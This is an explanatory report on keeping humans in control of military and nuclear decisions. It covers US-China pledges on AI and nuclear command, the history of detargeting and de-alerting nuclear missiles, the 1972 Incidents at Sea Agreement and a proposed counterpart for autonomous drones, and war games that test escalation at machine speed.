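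The Lima promise is nevertheless quite believable. A country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack gains very little by removing the president from the decision, and doing so risks accidental war. It would keep a person in the decision even if its rival didn't, which also limits the promise's value. In conventional combat, a drone that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't, so a promise of restraint there would change more behaviour but be much harder to trust.

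Early in 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first" and speed up the use of AI in intelligence and combat, CCTV News reported. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the Shenzhen understanding, but argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead. These positions are compatible as long as human approval takes little time, but they will conflict if commanders come to believe that the approval step is losing them battles.

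There is still a reasonable case for the statements. Both countries' nuclear plans can change, and a promise may be easier to obtain before there is a programme to give up. The Pentagon's reports on China's military describe a move towards launching on warning, before enemy missiles land. This would leave Chinese leaders much less time to decide, which would make automating more of the process more tempting. An official who opposed further automation could point out that Xi had publicly committed China to human control.

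The Lima sentence has also lasted longer than a routine summit phrase might. Chinese state television repeated it almost two years later, after the American presidency had changed parties. This is weak evidence of a norm, since repeating a sentence is as easy as saying it the first time, but other governments would now notice if either country abandoned it. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, argued similarly about the alert mechanism, telling Sedensky that it set a precedent other countries might follow.

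The most useful effect may be that officials now have a reason to ask each other questions. At the next session of the dialogue, an American official could ask whether "human control" covers the software that interprets a radar warning, and a Chinese official could ask what Bessent meant by "major". The answers would show whether the two governments mean the same thing by these terms, though they would not prove compliance. China could also use the action plan to put the military pledge in writing, or it could leave the pledge out again. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

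## Detargeting and de-alerting nuclear missiles

The Lima statement of 2024 keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control but sets no minimum time for making it. An American or Russian president warned of incoming missiles may have only a few minutes to decide, because both countries keep many of their own missiles ready to fire almost at once. Governments have tried to reduce this danger in two ways. Detargeting changes the settings in a missile's computer so that it no longer aims at the other country. De-alerting makes a physical change, such as removing the warhead, that imposes a minimum delay of hours or weeks before the missile can be launched.

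### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing one's own missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) explained in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* that the United States and Russia both relied on it because their silos and command posts were vulnerable. Russia's generals apparently feared that if they waited out an American attack, they could respond with only tens of missiles.

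A land-based missile flies between the two countries in less than 30 minutes. The American launch procedure for such missiles takes only two, according to Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. But a missile must also get well away from its silo before the enemy's warheads explode there. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive (2019) published, put the time from the president's decision to a high altitude at about seven minutes. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, estimated when satellites and radar would both have detected an attack. Together these figures give a rough timeline for an American president:

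| Minutes before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 to 30 | Russian missiles take off, and American satellites detect them |
| 20 to 25 | American radar confirms the attack |
| From then until 7 | Officers assess the warning and brief the president, who decides |
| 7 | Last moment for an order that gets the missiles away in time |
| 0 | The first warheads land |

This leaves 13 to 18 minutes, some of which officers need to assess the warning and reach the American president. A Russian president would have less time, because American submarines can fire from within 15 minutes' flight of Moscow. Podvig calculated that Russia might not have confirmation from a second source until ten minutes before impact. Neither president could undo a mistaken launch, since the missiles have no self-destruct command.

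The United States adopted a launch-on-warning posture in 1979, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. A critic inside the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes, but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". American officials have since said that they do not rely on launching on warning, while keeping the ability to do it.

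The most famous test of the system came on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off Norway. Officials activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase for the first time in an emergency. After about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for a response, officers concluded that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was a scientific probe. Norway had told Russia about it weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. A 1971 agreement required the superpowers to notify each other immediately of such alarms. Karas (2001) wrote in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* that, as far as is publicly known, Yeltsin did not use the hotline. The new US–China alert channel could also go unused.

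Specialists disagree about whether Russia or the United States is more likely to launch by mistake. Blair and colleagues worried about Russia, where only a third of the modern warning radars worked. Podvig thought Russian officers knew how poor their system was and would distrust a sudden alarm in peacetime. He was more worried about the American system, because it produces fewer false alarms, so its operators might believe one. If he is right, repairing Russia's radars could make an accident more likely by making officers trust the equipment more than they should.

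### Changing the targets

On 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that their strategic missiles would no longer have targets by 30 May (*Moscow Declaration*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994). Missile computers store several possible targets, and until then the everyday setting had come from a real war plan. The White House (1994) said that three of the four American missile types would hold no target information. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needs a constant reference point to keep its guidance aligned, so its crews would set it to an area of ocean. Russia told the United States that its measures were comparable, and the Moscow Times reported that Russia would remove the flight programs from its missiles.

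Crews could restore the old targets in seconds or minutes. Bruce Blair, who had served in the US Air Force's nuclear command, told a congressional subcommittee that retargeting a Russian missile took ten seconds. Detargeting therefore gives a president almost no extra time. It could still limit the damage from an accident, since a detargeted Minuteman III launched by mistake should land in the sea. But Blair and colleagues wrote that a Russian missile without a target would automatically switch back to its wartime target. If so, the agreement gave Americans less protection from an accidental launch than it gave Russians.

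Neither country could check what the other had done. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* noted that outside observers were not allowed to confirm the new settings. An inspector would have needed access to the computers that hold the war plans, the kind of inspection Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse. Even if a government had allowed the inspection, it could have restored the targets in ten seconds once the inspector left.

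Clinton nevertheless told audiences at least 130 times that Russian missiles no longer threatened America, by the count of Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman. In the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Weldon proposed making the president certify whether anyone could verify this. He had a political motive, because he thought the claim weakened support for defence spending. Ron Dellums, his Democratic opponent in the debate, agreed with him on the substance and objected mainly to the wording. Weldon said the Pentagon had already admitted in a report that verification was impossible.

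The United States and China made the same detargeting promise in June 1998, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). China had previously insisted that the United States also promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reported that Clinton refused and China agreed to detargeting anyway. Clinton said the agreement would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, which was plainly an overstatement. Ten days after the announcement, a Pentagon spokesman said he understood that no details had been worked out. He also said American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, so the United States had apparently promised something it was already doing.

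### The stand-down of 1991

Physical de-alerting had begun without a treaty more than two years before the Moscow Declaration. In late September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush stood down the American bombers that had been kept ready for decades to take off within minutes. The air force then unloaded their nuclear weapons and put them in storage. Bush also ended the alert for 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. Blair and colleagues wrote that these steps took only a few days.

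Mikhail Gorbachev responded a week later. He ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated, promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness, and confined rail-mobile missiles to their bases. Over the following months, both countries moved many thousands of short-range nuclear warheads into central storage.

This is the best example of rivals slowing their nuclear forces together, and it was quick because neither president waited for negotiators to agree on definitions or inspections. Bush also gave up little, because the missiles he took off alert were about to be scrapped under START I, an arms-reduction treaty, and the United States still had other submarines hidden at sea. The episode is weaker evidence that a government would do the same with weapons it expects to need.

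Gorbachev's decision to keep the rail missiles in their bases also made them easy targets, because they could no longer hide on the Soviet rail network. In 1997 Blair and colleagues listed them among the vulnerable forces that made Russia more inclined to launch on warning. A restraint that makes weapons easier to destroy can therefore increase the pressure to act fast.

### Delays from hours to months

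Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel wanted the United States to begin a larger round of unilateral steps and expected Russia to follow. Thomas Karas, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, examined their ideas and others in a study that he largely completed in 1998. The main proposals compare as follows:

| Measure | Time needed to reverse it | How a rival could check |
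|---|---|---|
| Disable the ignition or guidance of silo missiles | Hours, or at most days | Sample inspections and sensors on silo doors |
| Immobilise silo lids | Hours or more per silo | Sample inspections |
| Disable truck-mounted launchers | At least a few hours | Frequent inspections at bases |
| Remove warheads from land-based missiles | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for many | Satellites and inspections of missiles |
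| Keep submarines at sea on low readiness | About 18 to 24 hours | No simple method |
| Keep American submarines out of range | A day or more of sailing | Ask a chosen submarine to surface |

The simplest way to disable a silo missile is to pin open the switch that lets its engine ignite, as American crews did with the Minuteman IIs in 1991. No one can then fire the missile remotely until someone enters the silo and removes the pin. Karas pointed out that without detailed design information, a rival's inspectors could not be sure that a disabled part had no backup. Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals that would report by satellite if someone replaced a missing part.

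Removing warheads adds a much longer delay and is easier to check. START I already allowed each country to inspect a sample of the other's missiles and count their warheads. Putting the warheads back would be slow and conspicuous. Blair estimated that the United States would need years to reload its entire land-based force because it had so few trained crews and so little equipment. Russian experts objected that Russia had nowhere to store so many warheads. They considered instead using flat covers that would shelter the warheads but prevent the missiles from flying.

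Submarines are harder to check because their safety depends on nobody knowing where they are. Karas described a partial solution for a country that had promised to keep its submarines out of range. Its rival names one submarine, which must surface within a few hours. Observers fly out to confirm its position but report it only after an agreed delay, so the submarine has time to disappear again. The other submarines stay hidden. This check would show where the submarine was, but not how quickly it could fire.

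Under the 1997 plan, the United States would still have had up to 576 warheads on six undetectable submarines. Russia would have had between 128 and 400 on two submarines, plus a few on trucks hidden in the field. Both forces could have done appalling damage, but Russia's depended on two submarines staying hidden.

### The race to restore readiness

Critics of de-alerting argue that in a crisis both sides would hurry to make their missiles ready again, and that whoever finished first might strike. Suppose one side secretly starts restoring its missiles and needs *a* hours. Its rival notices after *d* hours and then needs *b* hours to restore its own. The first side will be the only one able to fire those missiles for

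*d* + *b* − *a* hours.

If both sides need 24 hours to re-alert their missiles and the rival notices six hours after the first side starts, the first side has a six-hour advantage. If the rival needs 72 hours instead, the advantage is 54 hours. When the advantage is zero or negative, starting first gains nothing.

A government that fears such a gap may begin returning its missiles to alert early, and its rival could easily mistake this for preparation to attack. The mobilisations of 1914 followed the same pattern. If both sides keep their missiles on alert, neither has to do anything visible when a crisis starts.

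Karas also argued that a false alarm is most likely to cause a war during a crisis, which is also when governments would probably put their missiles back on alert. De-alerting might then prevent accidents mainly in quiet periods, when leaders are least likely to believe a warning anyway.

He also saw the value of delay, which he illustrated with two gunslingers playing poker. If they wear their guns, each has to be ready to draw first. If they leave their guns with the bartender, they can still fetch them and fight, but they have time on the way to think about whether the quarrel is worth dying for.

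### Survivable forces and equal times

Schelling's remedy of survivable forces applies here too, since a country with submarines at sea does not need to launch quickly. Common Dreams (2015) made this argument in support of American and Russian generals who wanted both countries to give up launch on warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, proposed removing rapid-launch options from American war plans. Under this proposal, the United States would have no plan to return its land-based missiles to high alert in a crisis, and it could make the change without waiting for Russia.

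This answer is convincing for the United States but was less convincing for Russia, which in 1997 usually kept only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol. Taking only some missiles off alert doesn't solve the problem either. Podvig compared the forces of 2005 with smaller forces of 500 alert warheads on each side. He found that fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike on the smaller force, so Russia would still have had a reason to launch on warning.

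The two sides could also choose measures that take equally long to reverse, so that *a* and *b* are the same. Better monitoring would then shrink the remaining gap, *d*. But even with equal times, one side could have more warheads ready than the other. At the time, Russia's SS-18 missile carried ten warheads and the American Minuteman III carried three. If each side restored one missile a day, after ten days Russia would have 100 warheads ready and the United States would have 30. The United States, however, could have put its bombers back on alert within days and used them against Russian missiles that did not yet have their warheads back.

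Karas asked that any measure be verifiable and affordable, keep both sides' forces survivable, take the two sides equally long to reverse, and not disrupt arms-reduction talks. He found none that convincingly met all five conditions. He was more hopeful about de-alerting weapons the two countries had already agreed to scrap, because neither would need to race to restore them. That fits the experience of 1991, but de-alerting only those weapons would leave the missiles governments care about most on alert.

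### Podvig's case against verification

Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces then at Stanford University, proposed that each country take its missiles off alert without letting the other verify it. Disabling a missile prevents an accidental launch whether or not a foreign inspector confirms it. Verification serves to reassure the rival, and Podvig thought that tying de-alerting to verification had made de-alerting harder to achieve. Verification required intrusive inspections that the armed forces disliked, and it created the conditions for a race by letting each side see when the other's missiles were unavailable.

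Under Podvig's plan, a country would keep its entire force off alert most of the time but regularly bring it back to readiness in secret. An enemy could never identify a safe moment to attack and would have to assume that the missiles were ready. In a crisis, neither side would see the other returning its forces to alert, so neither would be provoked into racing to do the same. A government could do this alone and without announcing it. Podvig argued that bombers and patrolling submarines were already off alert in much this way, so only the land-based missiles would need to change.

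The argument is strong because it does not depend on trust. A government that fears its own false alarms gains from slowing its launch decisions whether or not its rival does the same, as long as the rival cannot exploit the delay. It therefore has little reason to cheat, and nobody needs to check. Keeping a delay secret would not protect drones in combat in the same way, because waiting can lose the engagement.

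The plan also has drawbacks. Since each side must assume that the other is on full alert, neither has any new reason to relax, and Podvig accepted that secret de-alerting would not build confidence. The plan also requires disabling missiles in ways that satellites and spies cannot detect. Podvig was sure that engineers could develop such methods but did not describe any in detail. If an enemy learned the schedule, the country would be exposed at the times it thought secrecy was protecting it.

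### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. That August, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that arms-control agreements built up over decades had collapsed. New START limited the number of weapons rather than their readiness, so its end did not cancel the promises of 1991 or 1994. But it ended the legal right to inspect missiles, which Blair and colleagues had counted on to verify de-alerting. Those inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

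In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Like the 1991 exchange, the offer needed no new treaty, but it concerned the number of weapons and would not have given either president more time to decide.

American policy in 2026 has put more emphasis on having nuclear forces available. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, testified that the department was increasing the president's nuclear options, according to *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). More options do not necessarily mean more missiles on alert, but a department that is adding them seems unlikely to offer long delays before launch.

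China also matters more than it did in the 1990s. Blair and colleagues expected American and Russian generals to insist on keeping perhaps hundreds of warheads each on high alert until Britain, France and China accepted similar limits. For decades, most analysts believed that China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which is a thorough form of de-alerting. If China is now moving towards launch on warning, as the Pentagon reports, the United States and Russia have a new reason to keep their missiles ready. A race to restore readiness could then involve three countries, each unsure which of the others had started it.

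## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and its proposed copy for autonomous vehicles

In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and both navies have mostly kept to them without inspectors. A captain who almost rams another ship can't hide it from the other crew, whereas a government can hide how ready its missiles are. Some specialists want similar rules for drones, whose behaviour is just as visible even though their software isn't.

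### Dangerous games in the 1960s

As the Soviet navy expanded in the 1960s, its ships and aircraft met the American fleet more often. Crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over decks and made mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. In the Sea of Japan, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships while keeping them away from a carrier's flight operations. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes both cases. A mock attack looks real until the last moment, so each of these encounters could have led a frightened captain to open fire.

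The two countries had no direct way to settle such disputes, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018). The United States took serious cases to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the spring of 1968 the United States proposed talks, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval officers then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this to practical discussion away from politics. The two sides signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit.

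### The rules of 1972

Ships had to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, even when one was spying on the other. They could not disrupt a formation or hinder a ship that was launching aircraft. The agreement banned simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships, and shining lights at the other side's bridge. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

The agreement required ships within sight of each other to signal their intentions, and the two navies worked out special signals in the first year. Each side normally had to give three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints went through naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, and delegations met every year to review what had happened. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or its weapons, as the American arms-control group FAS points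 out.

The agreement did not set a fixed distance for ships to keep from each other. The US Navy opposed fixed distances in 1972 and has continued to do so, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The programmer of an autonomous vehicle has to turn "well clear" into numbers instead of leaving a captain to judge what it means in a given sea.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The figures come second-hand from a retired admiral, with no definition of an incident. In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a history by the naval historian David Winkler, Bogart gives a total of more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviet navy alone would have passed that total in under eight years, so the two counts must measure different things.

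Other changes could also explain a fall in incidents. Relations between the superpowers were improving, and the American withdrawal from Vietnam removed one reason for the fleets to meet. The Middle East war of October 1973 is more persuasive evidence that the agreement helped, because relations were very tense then. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and no serious incident occurred between them.

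John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that the agreement had worked very well, though he had little reason to flatter the Soviet Union. When a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviet side complained.

The agreement did not prevent every breach. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and that a delay would let the Soviet Union claim the United States had broken the agreement. The delegation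 went to Moscow as planned (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

The meetings continued after the Cold War. In April 2016 a Russian jet passed an estimated 30 feet from the destroyer USS Donald Cook, and in June the two countries reaffirmed the agreement, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). The agreement hadn't prevented the close pass, but it at least gave the Americans a regular occasion to complain. The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020, and the navies met again in Moscow in May 2021.

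### Why it lasted without inspectors

When a ship makes a dangerous manoeuvre, the crew it threatens sees it almost immediately. In doing so, the crew learns nothing about the other ship's weapons that it could not already see. The agreement therefore mostly avoids the inspection trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

A collision can sink either ship, and neither navy gained much from a near miss, so their position resembled the assurance game. If one navy broke the rules, the other could do the same to its ships within days. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that fear of such reprisals restrains armed forces in war far more than international disapproval does.

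Secrecy also helped. In a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler writes that the US Navy stamped papers for the annual meetings to restrict them to American and Soviet readers. At one meeting in the 1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the agreement and said the pilot would be punished. An admiral would find it much harder to admit this if a video of the flight had already been on television.

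### The weaker arrangements with China

The United States and China have copied most of these rules. They set up annual consultations on maritime safety in 1998. In 2014 they and 19 other Pacific countries endorsed a common set of signals for unplanned encounters. That November the two defence ministries signed rules of behaviour for ships, and in 2015 added rules for aircraft.

Dangerous encounters have continued. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. Tom Shugart notes in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that Chinese warships have repeatedly risked collisions with American ships despite the 2014 rules. The rules may have prevented other incidents, but few people call them a success.

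The most important reason is probably that the two countries want different things. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity up to 200 miles from its coast, and the United States rejects the claim. Samuel Paparo, an American admiral, said he believed Chinese crews were under orders to be aggressive so that foreign forces would leave. If so, frightening encounters serve China's purpose, and rules meant to prevent accidents will not stop them. The U.S.-Soviet agreement failed in a similar dispute in February 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships passing through waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

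China also uses vessels outside its navy. In 2009 two cargo ships, directed by Chinese government vessels, tried to snag the cable that the US surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing. Pedrozo, who opposed copying the 1972 agreement for China, pointed out that a deal between navies would not cover such ships. Winkler was more hopeful. He suggested a deal between the US and Chinese governments, because Beijing has repeatedly ordered its defence ministry to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan.

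### The proposal for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around other countries' forces. Governments could also mark these systems, keep them out of certain areas, share information about where they deploy them and set up a hotline for incidents. The rules would need to be in writing, but they would not need to be legally binding.

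Unlike a captain, who can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", a machine only follows its programming, even in a situation nobody foresaw. Horowitz and Scharre therefore argue that governments should agree in advance on how their machines will behave when they meet. They focus on outward behaviour, which other forces can observe, because outsiders can't read a country's code.

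Shugart applied the same test to individual rules. A rival can check a drone's position, speed, lights and radio broadcasts, and sometimes whether it carries weapons, but can't readily check whether software or a remote operator is steering it, or under what conditions it will shoot. Rules about visible conduct may also suit China, which tends to see inspections as favoring the stronger side.

### Two drone boats near a disputed reef

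Suppose an armed American drone boat and an armed Chinese one are two nautical miles apart near a disputed reef, heading towards each other, each travelling at 30 knots. They close a mile every minute. If the rules forbid them to come within half a mile of each other, their operators have 90 seconds to prevent a breach. If both boats must also slow to 5 knots once they are within two miles, the operators have nine minutes. A rule about distance and speed thus creates a minimum delay, and either side can check compliance by radar.

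A fixed minimum distance would let a drone boat close a narrow channel to every other drone by sitting in it. The rules would need an exception for passing through, perhaps at low speed and on an announced course.

Each boat could broadcast whether it is operating autonomously and which radio frequency reaches its operators. It could also signal a loss of control, as ships already do by showing two red lights, one above the other, when they cannot manoeuvre normally. False signals would be easy to send. For example, a government might try to escape blame for a deliberate attack by claiming that the boat acted autonomously. The radio frequency is more useful because the other side can test it by calling.

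The hardest question is what a boat should do when it comes under fire. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that autonomous systems could fire only when fired upon. If everyone adopts this rule, it removes the motive for a surprise attack, but not the danger of a mistake. Suppose drone boats meet 50 times a day, and in one encounter in 10,000 a boat fires by accident. That would happen almost twice a year, and each time the other boat would shoot back before anyone could intervene.

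A stricter rule would forbid automatic return of fire. The boat could turn away, jam an incoming missile or shoot it down, but a person would have to approve any shot at the other vessel. An accident would then destroy one boat but kill no one. Navies might accept that risk for a cheap patrol boat, though probably not for boats protecting a carrier. A rival could also exploit the rule by sinking many boats at once.

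Finally, either side could call for a human operator. Both boats would stop or withdraw until an operator from each side had answered, and a boat that had lost contact with its operators would leave the area. This would work only if neither side jammed the other's communications. Shugart recommends shared radio frequencies and a promise not to blind the other side's navigation sensors or disrupt its control links.

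### What the other side still can't see

| Rule | What a rival can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and keep a distance | Position and speed | Whether software or a person chose the course |
| Signal autonomous operation | The signal | Whether it is true |
| No automatic return of fire | Whether the boat fires, and how soon | Who or what decided to fire |
| Answer a call for a human | Whether a reply comes, and how soon | Whether a person composed it |

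A rival can verify at sea that a boat waited a minimum time before firing, but not that a person approved the shot. Returning fire after half a second shows that nobody considered the decision, but a two-minute delay doesn't show that somebody did, since a computer can wait too. Verifying human approval would require trustworthy records of who decided.

The delay may be enough to prevent a flash war. The other side mainly needs time to explain a mistake and call back its own boats, and it gets that time whoever is in charge. But nobody can see whether a navy follows the rule on return fire until one of its boats has been attacked. A navy could program its boats to wait in peacetime and shoot back at once in a crisis, and its rival would only find out in the first exchange of fire.

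Removing the crew also weakens one of the reasons the 1972 agreement lasted. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Because no American died, Washington could more easily avoid escalation, but the absence of a crew also made harassing a drone less risky than harassing a ship with 300 sailors. Shugart expects governments may set such rules aside in a serious crisis, because attacking a drone lets them show resolve without killing anyone.

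A breach may also be harder to correct. The Soviet admiral could promise to punish his pilot, but a software fault may affect every boat of the same type, so an annual meeting would be far too slow. The other side could not inspect the software fix, though it could see whether the breaches stopped.

It is also not always clear who a drone belongs to. Private companies operate some for navies, and several countries may buy the same model. An agreement that covered only navies' own drones would miss those owned by companies, leaving the same gap that China's cargo ships used in 2009.

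### Steps towards an agreement

Specialists have done little work on the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop in a CNAS project that Founders Pledge had funded with $100,000. One participant believed people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for such systems that day than in all the time before.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, March 2026) again proposed the agreement for autonomous vehicles and suggested building on US–China maritime talks. The two militaries held such talks in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, cited the 1972 agreement when he called for confidence-building measures that included military AI. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 sets no rules for how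 drones behave.

Civilian regulators are also moving slowly. In June 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned to have a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in 2026 and a binding one in 2032. The code would not bind warships, but navies could borrow from it, as the 1972 agreement borrowed from the ordinary rules for preventing collisions.

Shugart suggests that the United States and its allies start by announcing rules for their own drones, while keeping the right to suspend those rules. The United States could then ask China for small amendments to the existing agreements, which do not properly cover uncrewed ships. A navy can fairly safely adopt rules on lights, radio frequencies and speed near other vessels by itself, because it loses little if its rival does not follow them. Adopting a ban on automatic return of fire alone is riskier, because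 it would tell the rival that the navy's boats would not fire back for several minutes after the first shot.

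## War games and simulations of machine-speed crises

A navy that stops returning fire automatically may lose boats it could have saved. Accepting that risk makes sense only if faster automated decisions make escalation more likely. The case for an agreement also assumes that governments under pressure will hand decisions to machines unless something restrains them. Researchers can't start a nuclear crisis to test these assumptions, so they run war games in which people or AI models play the leaders of rival countries.

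A single dramatic war game can change policy even though it provides little evidence. According to *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), a 1983 American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear war, which helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Rautenbach prefers experimental games, which simplify the rules and repeat the same crisis many times, changing one feature of it.

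### RAND's Pacific crisis

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes the game most relevant to machine speed. In its scenario, China is the strongest power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance its power, and all four countries have autonomous weapons.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan summarised the moves in December 2020. Early on, Japan and the United States held an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's AI then assigned a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which bewildered the American side. When the blockade failed, China began a submarine campaign and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines,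 China shot them down, and the allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China then fired missiles at both allied fleets, which withdrew.

Wong's team had wondered whether machines might destroy each other without anybody caring, but the first deaths "really raised the temperature", Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the main moves suggest that other causes mattered at least as much. Blockades and submarine campaigns are slow, and the allies sank the crewed submarine only after deciding that China had gone too far. The foundation also notes that the Americans could not tell what the Chinese AI's moves meant, and that attacking machines seemed a minor step because nobody would die. A minimum delay would not necessarily solve the first of these problems, since a strange order may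 be just as hard to interpret an hour later.

In RAND's game, the allies mostly let people make the decisions and put machines in the line of fire. RAND considered China's approach, in which machines decided and people were in the line of fire, much more likely to escalate. But the allies lost the initiative and China declared victory, a result that would tempt a government to break a promise to keep people in charge.

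A single game can't separate the effects of AI from those of China's strategy or the players' personalities. RAND called its work exploratory and asked for more games. A small expert game like this can reveal a chain of events that nobody had thought of, but not how likely it is.

Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, argued in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that machine speed would add to the pressure to strike first that Schelling described. Laird also warned that a machine programmed to exploit every opening might treat a rival's pause as a chance to attack, which would make slowing down alone dangerous. The arguments are plausible, but Laird did not test them.

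### Teams that gave away the launch decision

A larger set of games tested what people do when they might lose control of their nuclear weapons. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same crisis with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized a border region. Ninety-seven of the teams also played a second scenario, in which the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

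The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. In the third situation both sides had the weapon, and in the fourth neither did.

The teams' behavior did not fit Schelling's argument about haste, which suggests that a team in danger of losing its ability to launch would be tempted to fire first. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second, all of which had the cyber weapon. In that second scenario, 21% of the teams that had the cyber weapon and were not vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of the teams that had it and were also vulnerable. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the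 second said that the vulnerability made them more cautious about nuclear use.

Confidence was more dangerous than fear in these games. In the second scenario, more than 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans, although nothing in their briefing indicated it would work.

Schneider and colleagues report that "many" vulnerable teams delegated the launch decision to lower commanders or automated it, but they give no count. One team authorised commanders to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate autonomously if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

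This is the best evidence that pressure leads people to give up control, but the pressure came from a fear of being cut off, not a shortage of time. Every team had about three hours for the two scenarios, and nobody tested what teams would do with ten minutes. Some teams also delegated to people instead of machines, which the Lima sentence on human control would allow. Schneider and colleagues recommend command networks with fewer central hubs, which would be harder to disable. If the fear of being cut off drives automation, such networks could reduce the temptation without a treaty.

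Because so many teams played, the researchers could compare groups and see which circumstances changed their choices. But no opponent responded to a team's plan, and the second scenario began the same way whatever the team had done in the first. The design therefore can't show whether two frightened sides would drive each other towards war.

### Automation as a threat

Some of the teams that automated their forces wanted the neighbour to know. RAND's players likewise signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control, so a president who loses their nerve is less able to stop the retaliation.

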